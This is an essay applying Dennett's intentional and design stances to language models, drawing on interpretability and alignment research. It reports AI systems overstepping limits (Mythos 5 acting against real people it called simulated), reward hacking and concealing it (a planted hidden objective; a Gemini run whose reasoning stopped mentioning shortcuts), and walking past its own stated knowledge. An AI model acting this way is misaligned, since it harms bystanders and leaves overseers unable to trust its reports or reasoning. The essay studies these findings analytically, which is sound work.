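This is a good reply to the argument from influence, but it does not address random choice. People change plans when the first one fails or something better comes up, whereas the model might write "habit" on a second attempt even though nothing has changed. A defender could answer that, within each attempt, the words already written commit the model to an ending. After "His hunger was like a starving", hardly any ending but "rabbit" makes sense. Researchers could test this by blocking "rabbit" at different points in the line and seeing when the model can no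 longer switch smoothly to another rhyme.

In the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Williams calls the overall result mixed. In a more favourable paper, Williams, Nina Rajcic and others argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models.

### Decoding an agent's goal and trying to change it

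Two studies from 2026 examine a goal that takes longer to reach than a rhyme. In both, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b finds its way through mazes drawn in text. The prompt states the goal, and the researchers can calculate the best move from every square.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change how well a model did. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it reached the exit in every run. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Trying to reach the exit can't explain those moves. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

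The researchers also used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. In the densest mazes, where luck helps less, the figure was 37%.

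The researchers tested whether these representations guide the model by altering its activations to represent the agent or the goal on a different square. This changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Altering the activations for the maze description at every layer is close to showing the model a different maze, so the experiment doesn't establish that the probes found the state that acts as the goal.

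Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated the model's beliefs with probes and its preferences from its choices, then measured how far each move fell short of the best move by those standards:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

For example, suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is west of the exit and a 20% chance that it is east of it. If a move towards the exit is worth 10 and a move away is worth 0, moving east has an expected value of 8 and moving west has an expected value of 2. If the agent moves west, the gap between the two is 6. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of new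 moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

In three cases that the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. These cases are easier to interpret because the model gained nothing by ignoring what it had reported.

The model's written reasoning influenced its moves much more than the tested edits to its activations. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to its original move. Steering the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected the move in about 21% of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that information in the activations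 may still affect the model's moves in ways these edits did not reach.

These experiments also provide evidence about how firmly the model commits to a move. It changed its preferred move about six times on average, but typically settled on one about halfway through its reasoning. Adding one sentence that called its second choice correct could still change its preferred move. It did so in 62.5% of cases where the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, and in every case where it gave that move less than 70%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. The model therefore settles on a move but readily reconsiders, although a statement in its own reasoning that another move is right might be a good reason to reconsider.

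### A goal that researchers planted

Everyone knew the goal in these mazes, but *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and a large team, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a goal they knew nothing about. The team trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

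The model also exploited errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting. This is evidence that it had the goal of pleasing reward models, because a collection of separate habits would not have led it to new ways of pleasing them.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed to find it. The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the data, so the contest does not show how much looking inside the model helped them. In later experiments, the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and it revealed errors that it concealed as the assistant. Its training in concealment had apparently changed the assistant persona more than the model's other characters.

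A goal that nobody planned would be harder to find. The planted goal came from documents that described it in plain English, so the training data contained clues and the model learned clear concepts that a probe or a search could detect. The researchers also knew what the goal was and could tell the teams when they had found it. An unplanned goal could develop from rewards alone, with no document that names it, and it might be only half-formed or active in a few kinds of task. If investigators found nothing, they would not know whether they had missed a goal or there was none to find.

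### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Investigators can also test a model's reasons without examining its internal states, by changing what they tell it. During the UK AI Security Institute's challenge in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and stated that they were simulated. If it acted because it believed this, its conduct resembles an honest mistake, and correcting the belief should have stopped it.

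*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where nothing the model did could affect anyone. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the action and replaced misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the person was a real human unconnected with the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. Finally, they either let the model resume its task or asked it direct questions about the person.

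After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the exercise. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 runs. A run counted as continuing even if the model only prepared to act. The model might still sometimes stop, but these results make it unlikely that it would do so more than about one time in nine.

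Mythos 5's answer to a direct question was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. It is harder to say what the model believed while it worked, because the researchers questioned it separately from the task. Mythos 5 sometimes still reasoned that the person was simulated, despite what the summary said. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned it after each turn, and it said that the person was simulated more often as the task went on, although it had received no good evidence for this. The returning belief might still help to cause the action, but the task seems to be producing the belief.

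Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the person was real. In one, Mythos 5 took the person's use of AI tools as a sign that they were artificial. In another, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so anyone blocking a solution had to be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

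The direction of these errors is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The person was real, so a model that reasoned badly without any motive would also have tended to wrongly call them simulated. A better test would include cases where the model could finish its task only if the person were real. If the model then argued badly that the person was real, the task would be the likely cause.

The rival explanation is that Mythos 5's training generalized differently to questions and to long tasks. Training on questions may have taught it to recognise harm, while training on long tasks mainly taught it to finish them. This explanation doesn't require a motive for self-deception, just as gpt-oss-20b needed none to walk into a wall it had reported. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) defends a requirement that the model may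 not meet if different processes answer the questions and carry out the task. It may then have too little unity of purpose for us to say what its reason was. Järviniemi and colleagues say that assessing this explanation would require detailed information about the training.

The two explanations are compatible, since training that rewards finished tasks could also reward convenient conclusions. But they lead to different predictions about which facts the model will ignore. If it simply makes poor use of information during long tasks, it should also overlook facts that affect its chances of success, whereas if its reasoning is motivated, it should use those facts and neglect the ones that count against continuing. Researchers could compare the two explanations by including both kinds of fact in the same summary.

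Some existing evidence suggests selective neglect. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried its unauthorised action to the last stage in 60% of runs. When it stopped earlier, it mainly cited a practical obstacle, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly said that continuing would be harmful or outside its task. Facts about obstacles therefore seem to have influenced Mythos 5 more than facts about harm did. These are again only stated reasons, but they fit a result from the first experiment. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary could control its behaviour, but an instruction had far more effect than evidence that someone would get hurt.

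Other models showed similar gaps. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often said, when asked, that going on would harm real people, in circumstances where they went on anyway. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Perhaps a question about harm makes a model consider something it would otherwise overlook. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went on contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Researchers could check this by having the model answer the question during the task and keeping its answer in view afterwards. A model that then stopped would have known about the harm without taking it into account, while one that went on would need more than a reminder.

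## What knowledge of design adds to the intentional stance

Mythos 5 may have reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, or its training may have taught it one thing about answering questions and another about finishing long tasks. Anyone who knew exactly how Anthropic trained it could choose between these explanations more easily. The design stance depends on such knowledge, whereas an observer taking the intentional stance asks only what it would be rational for the model to do.

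### When a system goes wrong

The intentional stance works worst on irrational behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett writes that an observer whose predictions fail first supposes that the creature misheard or wanted something else. If the failures continue, the observer has to list exceptions, such as subjects on which the creature ignores an elementary rule of logic. Eventually the observer relies entirely on this list, and so predicts from how the creature functions instead of from what is rational. Dennett compares this to the way an asylum attendant handles a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion.

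Facts about design can also show that an apparent failure of reasoning has another cause. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which could look like an inability to count. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception. If this explanation is right, the model should also struggle to spell words backwards, but have much less trouble counting the items on a shopping list.

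An observer who knows what a part is for can judge whether it has failed, but predicting the failure usually takes the physical stance, as with the alarm clock full of liquid helium. Dennett makes an exception for a machine designed to break down after a certain time. For a language model, the relevant physical facts might include a faulty chip or a corrupted weights file.

When people say a language model has malfunctioned, its chips usually work and its weights are intact. This is true of a sycophantic model, so anyone who calls its flattery a malfunction must be judging it by some standard other than whether its parts are damaged.

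### Specifications, training histories and selected functions

Three kinds of evidence about a model's design could supply that standard:

- The developer's specification describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is an example.
- The training history records which texts the model learned from and which behaviour earned rewards.
- The selected function of an internal part is the effect for which training favoured it.

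A model's specification can differ from what its training rewarded. Suppose the specification forbids flattery, but the people who rated the model's answers preferred flattering ones. Sycophancy then violates the specification even though training rewarded it, and an internal part that estimates what the user hopes to hear is doing what training selected it to do.

In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue that Dennett's design stance is really two stances. Someone taking the intentional designer stance asks what a designer wanted a thing to do, and so has to treat the designer as a rational agent. Someone taking the teleological design stance assigns a purpose without assuming anything about a designer, like a person who buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. The two stances can assign different purposes to the same object. Certain Babylonian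 vessels containing iron and copper would work as batteries, but their makers may have used them to hold sacred scrolls and believed that the metals warded off divine terror.

A specification belongs with the intentional designer stance because it states what the developer intends, not what training achieved. It is a good guide to the model only to the extent that training worked. The developer also does not design the internal parts that produce the model's answers. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* uses this to argue for preferring the intentional stance, because programmers write ordinary software to carry out their own solutions, whereas developers train a model to find its own. A reader replied in the comments that one can treat the training process as the designer, much as biologists treat evolution. Nobody writes the rules an image classifier follows, but it is more helpful to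 think of it as designed by training to sort images than as having beliefs and desires.

Some philosophers would object that there is no design without a designer. Lynne Rudder Baker raised a different problem in 1987, arguing that the design stance tends to collapse into the intentional stance if malfunction depends on what designers or users intend, and into the physical stance if it does not. Vermaas and colleagues concede that separating the two design stances does not solve Baker's problem. For questions about a model's traits, it is usually enough to say whose standard one is using. For example, a developer can call flattery a fault while agreeing that training selected it.

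Researchers have begun to study training histories systematically. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, and so identifies the best stage for Google to intervene. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards. OpenAI recommends tracking a model's reasoning about oversight throughout training, partly because the model may stop writing that reasoning in a form people can read.

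Even a complete record of rewards is not enough to determine what a model learned. In an example Dennett used against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, a man earns a reward whenever he presses the button under the longer of two pictures. If he then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, he will choose the line that looks longer. The rewards depended on real length, but he learned to go by apparent length, which matched real length throughout his training. Similarly, rewards for honest answers might teach a model to write whatever its graders take to be honest, and the difference would show only where the graders were wrong.

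### Whether interpretability belongs to the design stance

Dennett's account implies that interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, often falls outside the design stance. He says that a diagram is a design only if it carries information about what the parts do for the system. A radio engineer's wiring diagram is a design because each symbol stands for a component with a task. A gene is only a diagram, although it gives an organism a certain design.

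A record of every activation in a language model is a diagram in this sense. So is the causal finding that subtracting a certain direction from the activations makes replies less flattering. These descriptions leave out the chips, so they are not literally physics, but researchers use them as they would use the physical stance, to calculate what will follow from the model's present state. Researchers take the design stance when they add that the direction's function is to estimate what the user hopes to hear. They can then predict replies in new conversations by assuming that it works properly.

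It also matters who assigns the function. In an example from Vermaas and colleagues, investigators of an explosion in a gas tank find that a light switch gave off a spark and so functioned as a detonator, though nobody designed it for this. Similarly, when researchers use a direction to make a model malicious, that is its function for them, whatever it normally does in the model.

To show that training selected a part for some effect, researchers would need evidence that the effect helped the model earn rewards or predict text. They could remove the part at several stages of training and see what got worse. The order in which abilities appear also helps. Olmo checkpoints could distinguish tests from real use before any assistant training, so assistant training did not create this ability as a way to improve their conduct in tests, though it may have put the ability to that use.

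### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which knowing the training history changes what one should infer from a model's behaviour. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

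| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

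If shortcuts became 26% more common over the run, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

Clean reasoning, which doesn't mention a shortcut, therefore became weaker evidence of an honest solution. Suppose the model took shortcuts on 20% of tasks at the start and 25% at the end, and never mentioned them when it solved a task properly. Among tasks with clean reasoning, the share where the model took a shortcut would have risen from about 3% to about 11%.

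Someone who saw only the transcripts would probably call the later model more scrupulous, because it seems to think about cheating much less. Someone who knows about the penalty has a better explanation, which is that training discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts. Given the penalty, the transcripts are weak evidence that the model is scrupulous, though they would support that conclusion if it had been trained without one.

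This history does not show that the model is deceitful, because it may have lost the habit of writing certain words without aiming to hide what it does. If it were trying to hide its shortcuts, we would expect it to conceal them even where the penalty never applied, such as in its answers to direct questions, and to find another way of concealing them when one failed. Google's run did not contribute to any production model, so it is not evidence about the character of Gemini 4 Argon.

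Someone who checked the solutions could have found the shortcuts the model didn't mention without knowing its training history. That history is most useful where solutions are hard to check, and it helps show which transcripts to distrust. Because the penalty was for shortcuts, the model's silence about them became much weaker evidence that it hadn't taken any, but its reasoning about, say, a point of chemistry may have been as candid as before.

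A model trained without such a penalty may still give misleading reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts while writing that they were really solving the problem. Their training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. This may have discouraged them from writing about cheating, since the original models seldom did. Models trained without the KL penalty had less misleading reasoning but showed more emergent misalignment, behaving worse in other situations.

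### Two black boxes

Google's case shows what an observer can miss by reading a model's words and ignoring its training. Dennett devised a thought experiment about the opposite mistake. *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, by jacktlab, retells the experiment and applies it to language models.

A wire connects two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red light and a green one. Pressing one button always makes the red light flash, and pressing the other always makes the green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 ones and zeros along the wire, and the string changes from press to press. Scientists open the boxes and can trace, switch by switch, how any given string leads to its flash. But they cannot say what all the strings that produce red have in common. When they make up new strings, almost none makes either light flash.

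The builders, Al and Bo, eventually explain. Each box contains a large store of facts and a program for drawing conclusions from them. The first button makes A pick something it "believes", write it in English and pad it out with random digits. B translates the sentence into its own programming language, a Swedish version of Lisp, and checks it against its own store. The red light means that B agrees. When A sends something it takes to be false, the green light comes on, which means that B also judges it false. The red strings are all true, or at least both boxes treat them as true.

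Dennett concludes that nothing can replace the intentional stance here. The scientists knew every cause of every flash and still missed a regularity that exists only at the level of meaning. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model by tracing every step from a user's proud remark to a generous review, and from a user's irritated reply to a retracted answer, without noticing that both outputs are what the user hoped for.

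The story shows the limits of purely mechanical knowledge more than the limits of design knowledge. The scientists had a perfect diagram but did not know what any part was for, and they solved the puzzle only when the builders told them. But the builders already explain the design in terms of sentences, facts and agreement, so knowing the design in this case means knowing what the strings mean.

jacktlab adds a character who correctly predicts the lights for 95% of new strings. He might have traced thousands of circuits on paper each time, but he has much more probably discovered the rule. If a language model learned to predict the lights equally well, that would be good evidence that it had learned to decode the strings and compare them with what it knows. It is evidence from behaviour about internal structure, and its strength comes from knowing how little room the model has to memorise.

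### Whether a causal history makes mental terms unnecessary

If a model flatters because raters rewarded flattery during training, a sceptic may say that calling it "sycophantic" explains nothing more. Grzankowski and colleagues call this an etiological debunking argument, because it appeals to how a behaviour came about. They say it needs two premises. The first is that the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other. The second is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

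Many such arguments fail because both explanations can be true. An honest person's upbringing may explain their honesty without making them any less honest. Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word here is a task in logic, so learning by predicting words does not show that the model cannot reason. Appeals to mechanism have a similar weakness. Anyone who says that a model has no beliefs because it only multiplies matrices must either deny that people have beliefs, since their behaviour can also be explained in terms of nerve cells, or explain why the cases differ.

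Where the explanations do compete, debunkers usually say that theirs is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It learned to predict text" would fit any output, so it gives no reason to expect one output over another. "It can work out what other people believe" implies that the model will succeed at a range of new tasks, and could turn out to be false.

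This is a good reply to sweeping histories, but a specific history can discredit a particular piece of evidence for a trait. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would plausibly produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. Similarly, if character training starts from a constitution of first-person statements that includes "I am honest", that sentence in the model's output is poor evidence that it is honest. Google's penalty explains the results better than the idea that the model had stopped considering shortcuts, because the shortcuts continued. Neither history makes trait words useless, and "inclined to take shortcuts" still describes Google's model well.

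A stronger claim is that a system with the wrong kind of history cannot have certain mental states. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model cannot write with a reader's thoughts in mind, because its training involved no communication with anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system might learn to represent people's states of mind in order to predict what they write, or to earn rewards based on what people prefer. Someone could similarly claim that a model trained to please raters can never be honest, but they would need to defend a theory on which honesty must have a certain origin.

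In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that mental terms are worth using when they unify facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. An animal may seek food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. Its physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that these behaviours share with one another but not with the rest of what it does, so saying that it wants food unifies them. A thermostat is different, because one simple mechanism already unifies everything it does.

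This creates a difficulty for research on trait directions. If a single direction caused all of a model's flattery, the word "sycophancy" might seem as unnecessary as talk of a thermostat's desires, yet a realizer functionalist would say that researchers had found the sycophancy. The functionalist is right if the direction responds to proud remarks, political slogans and irritated replies, because it is hard to say what these have in common without mentioning what the user wants to hear. If the direction responded only to exclamation marks, it would be more like the thermostat, because we could describe what it responds to without mentioning what the user wants to hear.

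### Dennett on internal structure

Dennett denied that belief consists in having a particular internal structure, though he did not think structure was irrelevant. In 1971 he predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction does not depend on any theory of how mathematicians' brains work, so its success cannot confirm one. Lancaster University's course notes *Instrumentalism 2* summarise another of his examples. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally simulates Mary with a different design. From the intentional stance all three are the same system, so if Mary is honest, Ruth and Sally are too.

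He also thought psychologists could not stop at the intentional stance, because it takes rationality for granted. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has taken out what Dennett calls a loan of intelligence, since something must understand the message. The theorist repays the loan by finding mechanisms that produce the same effect without understanding anything. Researchers who say that a feature tells the rest of a model what the user wants have taken out the same kind of loan.

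In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defends a comparison between beliefs and centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, so nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. But someone who discovers lead in one of the legs should change their estimate of where the centre of gravity is. Learning about a model's design can likewise change our estimate of its traits, even if no trait is a part of the model.

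Dennett accepted a further role for design that Ruth Millikan had proposed. As Vermaas and colleagues report, Millikan argued that if a creature had come to behave rationally by pure accident, it would be foolish to expect it to continue. In her view, we can expect rational behaviour to continue only if something, such as natural selection, designed the creature for it. This is too strong, because Block's lookup table would go on giving sensible answers even if it had arisen by accident. A lasting structure supports the expectation, and a history of selection is good evidence of such a structure. A model's record of honest answers is therefore a better guide to its future behaviour if training rewarded honesty under many conditions than if the honesty was a by-product of something else.

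On this view, design evidence often corrects an intentional reading, because an observer who ignores the tokens or the penalty will predict badly. It is harder to say whether such evidence can decide between two readings that predict equally well. Suppose one observer calls a model honest, while another thinks that, like model C, it tells the truth because it takes every conversation for a test. If the training records show that honest answers earned rewards only when the prompt mentioned an examiner, the second reading becomes more likely. Dennett could agree, since the records also suggest how further training would change the model, and the two readings differ about that. If the two readings agreed about every possible future, including every course of training, he would see no further fact for the records to reveal. Someone who thinks honesty is an internal cause would still treat the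 records as evidence about which cause the model has.

Design evidence seldom fully replaces the intentional stance. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and a language model has billions of weights that nobody chose individually. Most descriptions of its internal parts also rely on intentional terms, as when researchers say that a part estimates what the user hopes to hear. Design evidence could most plausibly replace the intentional stance when no sensible set of beliefs and desires fits the behaviour. For example, if a model correctly reports a wall and then walks into it, facts about its training may predict its next move better than any desire we could attribute to it.

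## Whether internal evidence depends on behaviour after all

Researchers look inside a model partly because its behaviour can mislead them. But they can't identify an internal state as honesty or deceit without already having some idea of which replies are honest, and that idea usually comes from behaviour. Critics of mechanistic accounts have raised four related objections, which concern the labels on a probe's training examples, the number of directions with the same effect, the artificial states that steering creates, and the range of contexts in which researchers observe a model.

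### Labels that come from behaviour

Researchers train a probe for deception on examples they have already labelled deceptive or honest. They base the labels on what the model said, or assume that it deceived when instructed to. If they mistake something else for deception, the probe will learn to detect that instead, and it will still score well on new examples labelled the same way.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception they can confidently label. A strategic deceiver tries to cause a false belief to bring something about, as a poker player does by bluffing. An opossum that plays dead also misleads, but by reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden could be doing either, and one way to find out is to see whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. Like the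 opossum, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play makes other examples ambiguous. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts such a reply as dishonest. When researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

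In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that Gemini had probably come to believe the claim, in which case it wasn't lying. By contrast, when they told Gemini to stop role-playing after the MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself correctly.

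The paper considers five ways round the problem and finds limits to each:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They would still have to establish what it believes.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but would then label any deception that it doesn't write down as honest.
- They could train a false belief into a model. To check that the training had worked, they would need the same methods as for any other belief.
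- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict their words. But deception outside staged scenarios has more rival explanations.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic ones. Without strategic examples, they can't test whether it does.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much a truth probe's accuracy depends on its training examples. It compares probes trained only in contexts where models were not deceiving anyone with probes trained in both deceptive and non-deceptive contexts. When a model answers honestly, the answer it takes to be true is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. On deceptive answers, the probes trained only in non-deceptive contexts had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every pair of statements the wrong way round, as one would expect if they had learned to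 detect the coming answer. The probes trained in both contexts scored 1.000 at the final layer, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely and did so in every relevant trial.

Mixing the contexts worked because the researchers knew which answers were true. Nobody has an equally independent record of which replies a model meant to be deceptive. *Rift* (2026) tries to address this by letting models invent their own lies instead of telling them what to say. A Qwen model lied on 24 of 35 facts and a Phi-3 model on 11. *Rift* compared each lie with a truthful reply about the same fact, given when a prompt asked the model to help a teammate. Every lie had a higher "residual rank" (roughly the number of independent directions over which the activations spread). But the lies and the truths came from different prompts, so the measure may partly reflect the difference between helping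 a teammate and facing an opponent. Truthful replies to the same prompt that produced the lies would be a better comparison.

Putnam's example of polio suggests that a probe can be more accurate than its labels, in which case the labelling objection is not decisive. Finding the polio virus let doctors correct diagnoses based on symptoms. Researchers could similarly start from imperfect labels, find a cause that most of the labelled examples share, and use it to correct the labels on the rest.

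This requires a shared cause. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* predicts that simpler kinds of deception will have separate mechanisms. It also describes a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack, although no part of the program represents that attack. Each instance emerges separately from the program's search through possible moves. If a model's dishonesty were like this, it would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but better labels would not help find a probe for it.

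### Many directions with the same effect

Steering seems less dependent on labels, because researchers change a state and see what happens. But Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many directions can have the same effect on a model's output.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes these scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of how much each score responds to each activation. The null space of J is the set of vectors that J maps to zero. Adding a small vector from the null space along with v therefore gives approximately the same scores as adding v alone.

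Take a model with three activations and only two words to choose from, "brilliant" and "flawed":

```
J = | 1  0  1 |
    | 0  1  1 |
```

The top row adds the changes in the first and third activations to the score for "brilliant", and the bottom row adds the changes in the second and third to the score for "flawed". Steering with v = (2, 0, 0) raises "brilliant" by 2 and leaves "flawed" unchanged. The vector n = (1, 1, −1) is in the null space, since 1 − 1 = 0 in both rows. Subtracting n twice from v gives w = (0, −2, 2), which is perpendicular to v but has the same effect on both scores. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the model's flattery normally runs along v or w.

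The size of the null space in real models is less clear. These models score tens of thousands of tokens and have only a few thousand activations at each layer, so J need not have a null space at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it is very large, because a Llama model's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the later layers ignore changes in the other dimensions. They also used only 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one point, the points could not have spread over more than 199 dimensions in any model.

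Their experiments support a somewhat different conclusion. When they added random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector, automatic classifiers gave the resulting text almost the same scores for traits such as politeness. But a direct check showed that a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the token scores 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had. Vectors like these were not in the null space, because they changed the output in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect.

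This may be the more serious problem for research on traits. A sycophancy score is coarse, and many different changes to a model can raise or lower it by the same amount. The earlier finding that vectors for sceptics and judges reduce sycophancy could be an example.

Researchers could narrow the choice between v and w in several ways. They could test a wider range of prompts, because J changes from prompt to prompt. If the top row became (1, 0, 0) for a second prompt, v would still raise "brilliant" by 2 but w would do nothing. They could also record the activations when nobody is steering the model. If a user's proud remark moves the activations along v, v is the better candidate, since a functional role includes a state's usual causes. Finally, they could check each vector's effects on other internal states, since a vector that leaves the next word unchanged might still alter the model's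 assessment of the user's draft.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest adding assumptions about structure, which they did not test. For example, one might assume that a trait's cause involves few activations or works the same way in every setting. Such assumptions could pick out a single direction, but only if there were independent reasons to believe them.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. In the example, v and w share the component (4/3, −2/3, 2/3), and the rest of each vector has no effect. If two directions had the same causes and effects for every prompt and every other internal state, a functionalist would have no reason to ask which of them was really sycophancy.

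### States that no prompt produces

Steering also bypasses the ordinary causes of a state. A proud user elicits flattery from a model by writing something, while a researcher does it by adding numbers to the model's activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that no prompt could produce the resulting states.

Prompts consist of separate tokens, so the activations they can produce are scattered points. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even a vector chosen to land on one would miss at the next token.

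They also searched for matching prompts in three small models, using a method that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. In another experiment, they showed a model up to 64 harmful questions with answers. With enough examples, the model refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The examples and the steering apparently reduced refusals in different ways, so someone who had studied only the steering would have been wrong to conclude that the examples worked the same way.

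The proof is weaker evidence than this experiment because it concerns only exact matches between steered and ordinary states. It would apply equally to a steering vector a billion times smaller, which nobody would expect to change how a model works. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to ordinary ones, but for the study of traits, that closeness matters less than whether the later layers process the steered state in the usual way.

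Causal interventions do not always show what normally causes a model's behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can activate hidden pathways, and offers no general method for telling when this has affected a conclusion. If adding a sycophancy vector produced flattery through a pathway that no user's remark ever activates, the experiment would not explain why the model usually flatters people.

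Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases deliberately. They gave four language models extra pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the activations outside their normal pattern. They then intervened to change simple choices, such as whether a sentence about a king continued with "he" or "she". They switched the extra pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

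On the "he" or "she" task, two standard measures of distance from ordinary states did worse than chance at picking out these misleading successes, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading interventions produced activations that were, if anything, closer to normal than those from the other interventions. A better check forces each unit in the later layers back into the range it has when the model gives the same answer without intervention, then measures how much of the answer remains. This check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove units outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within range and only the combination was unusual.

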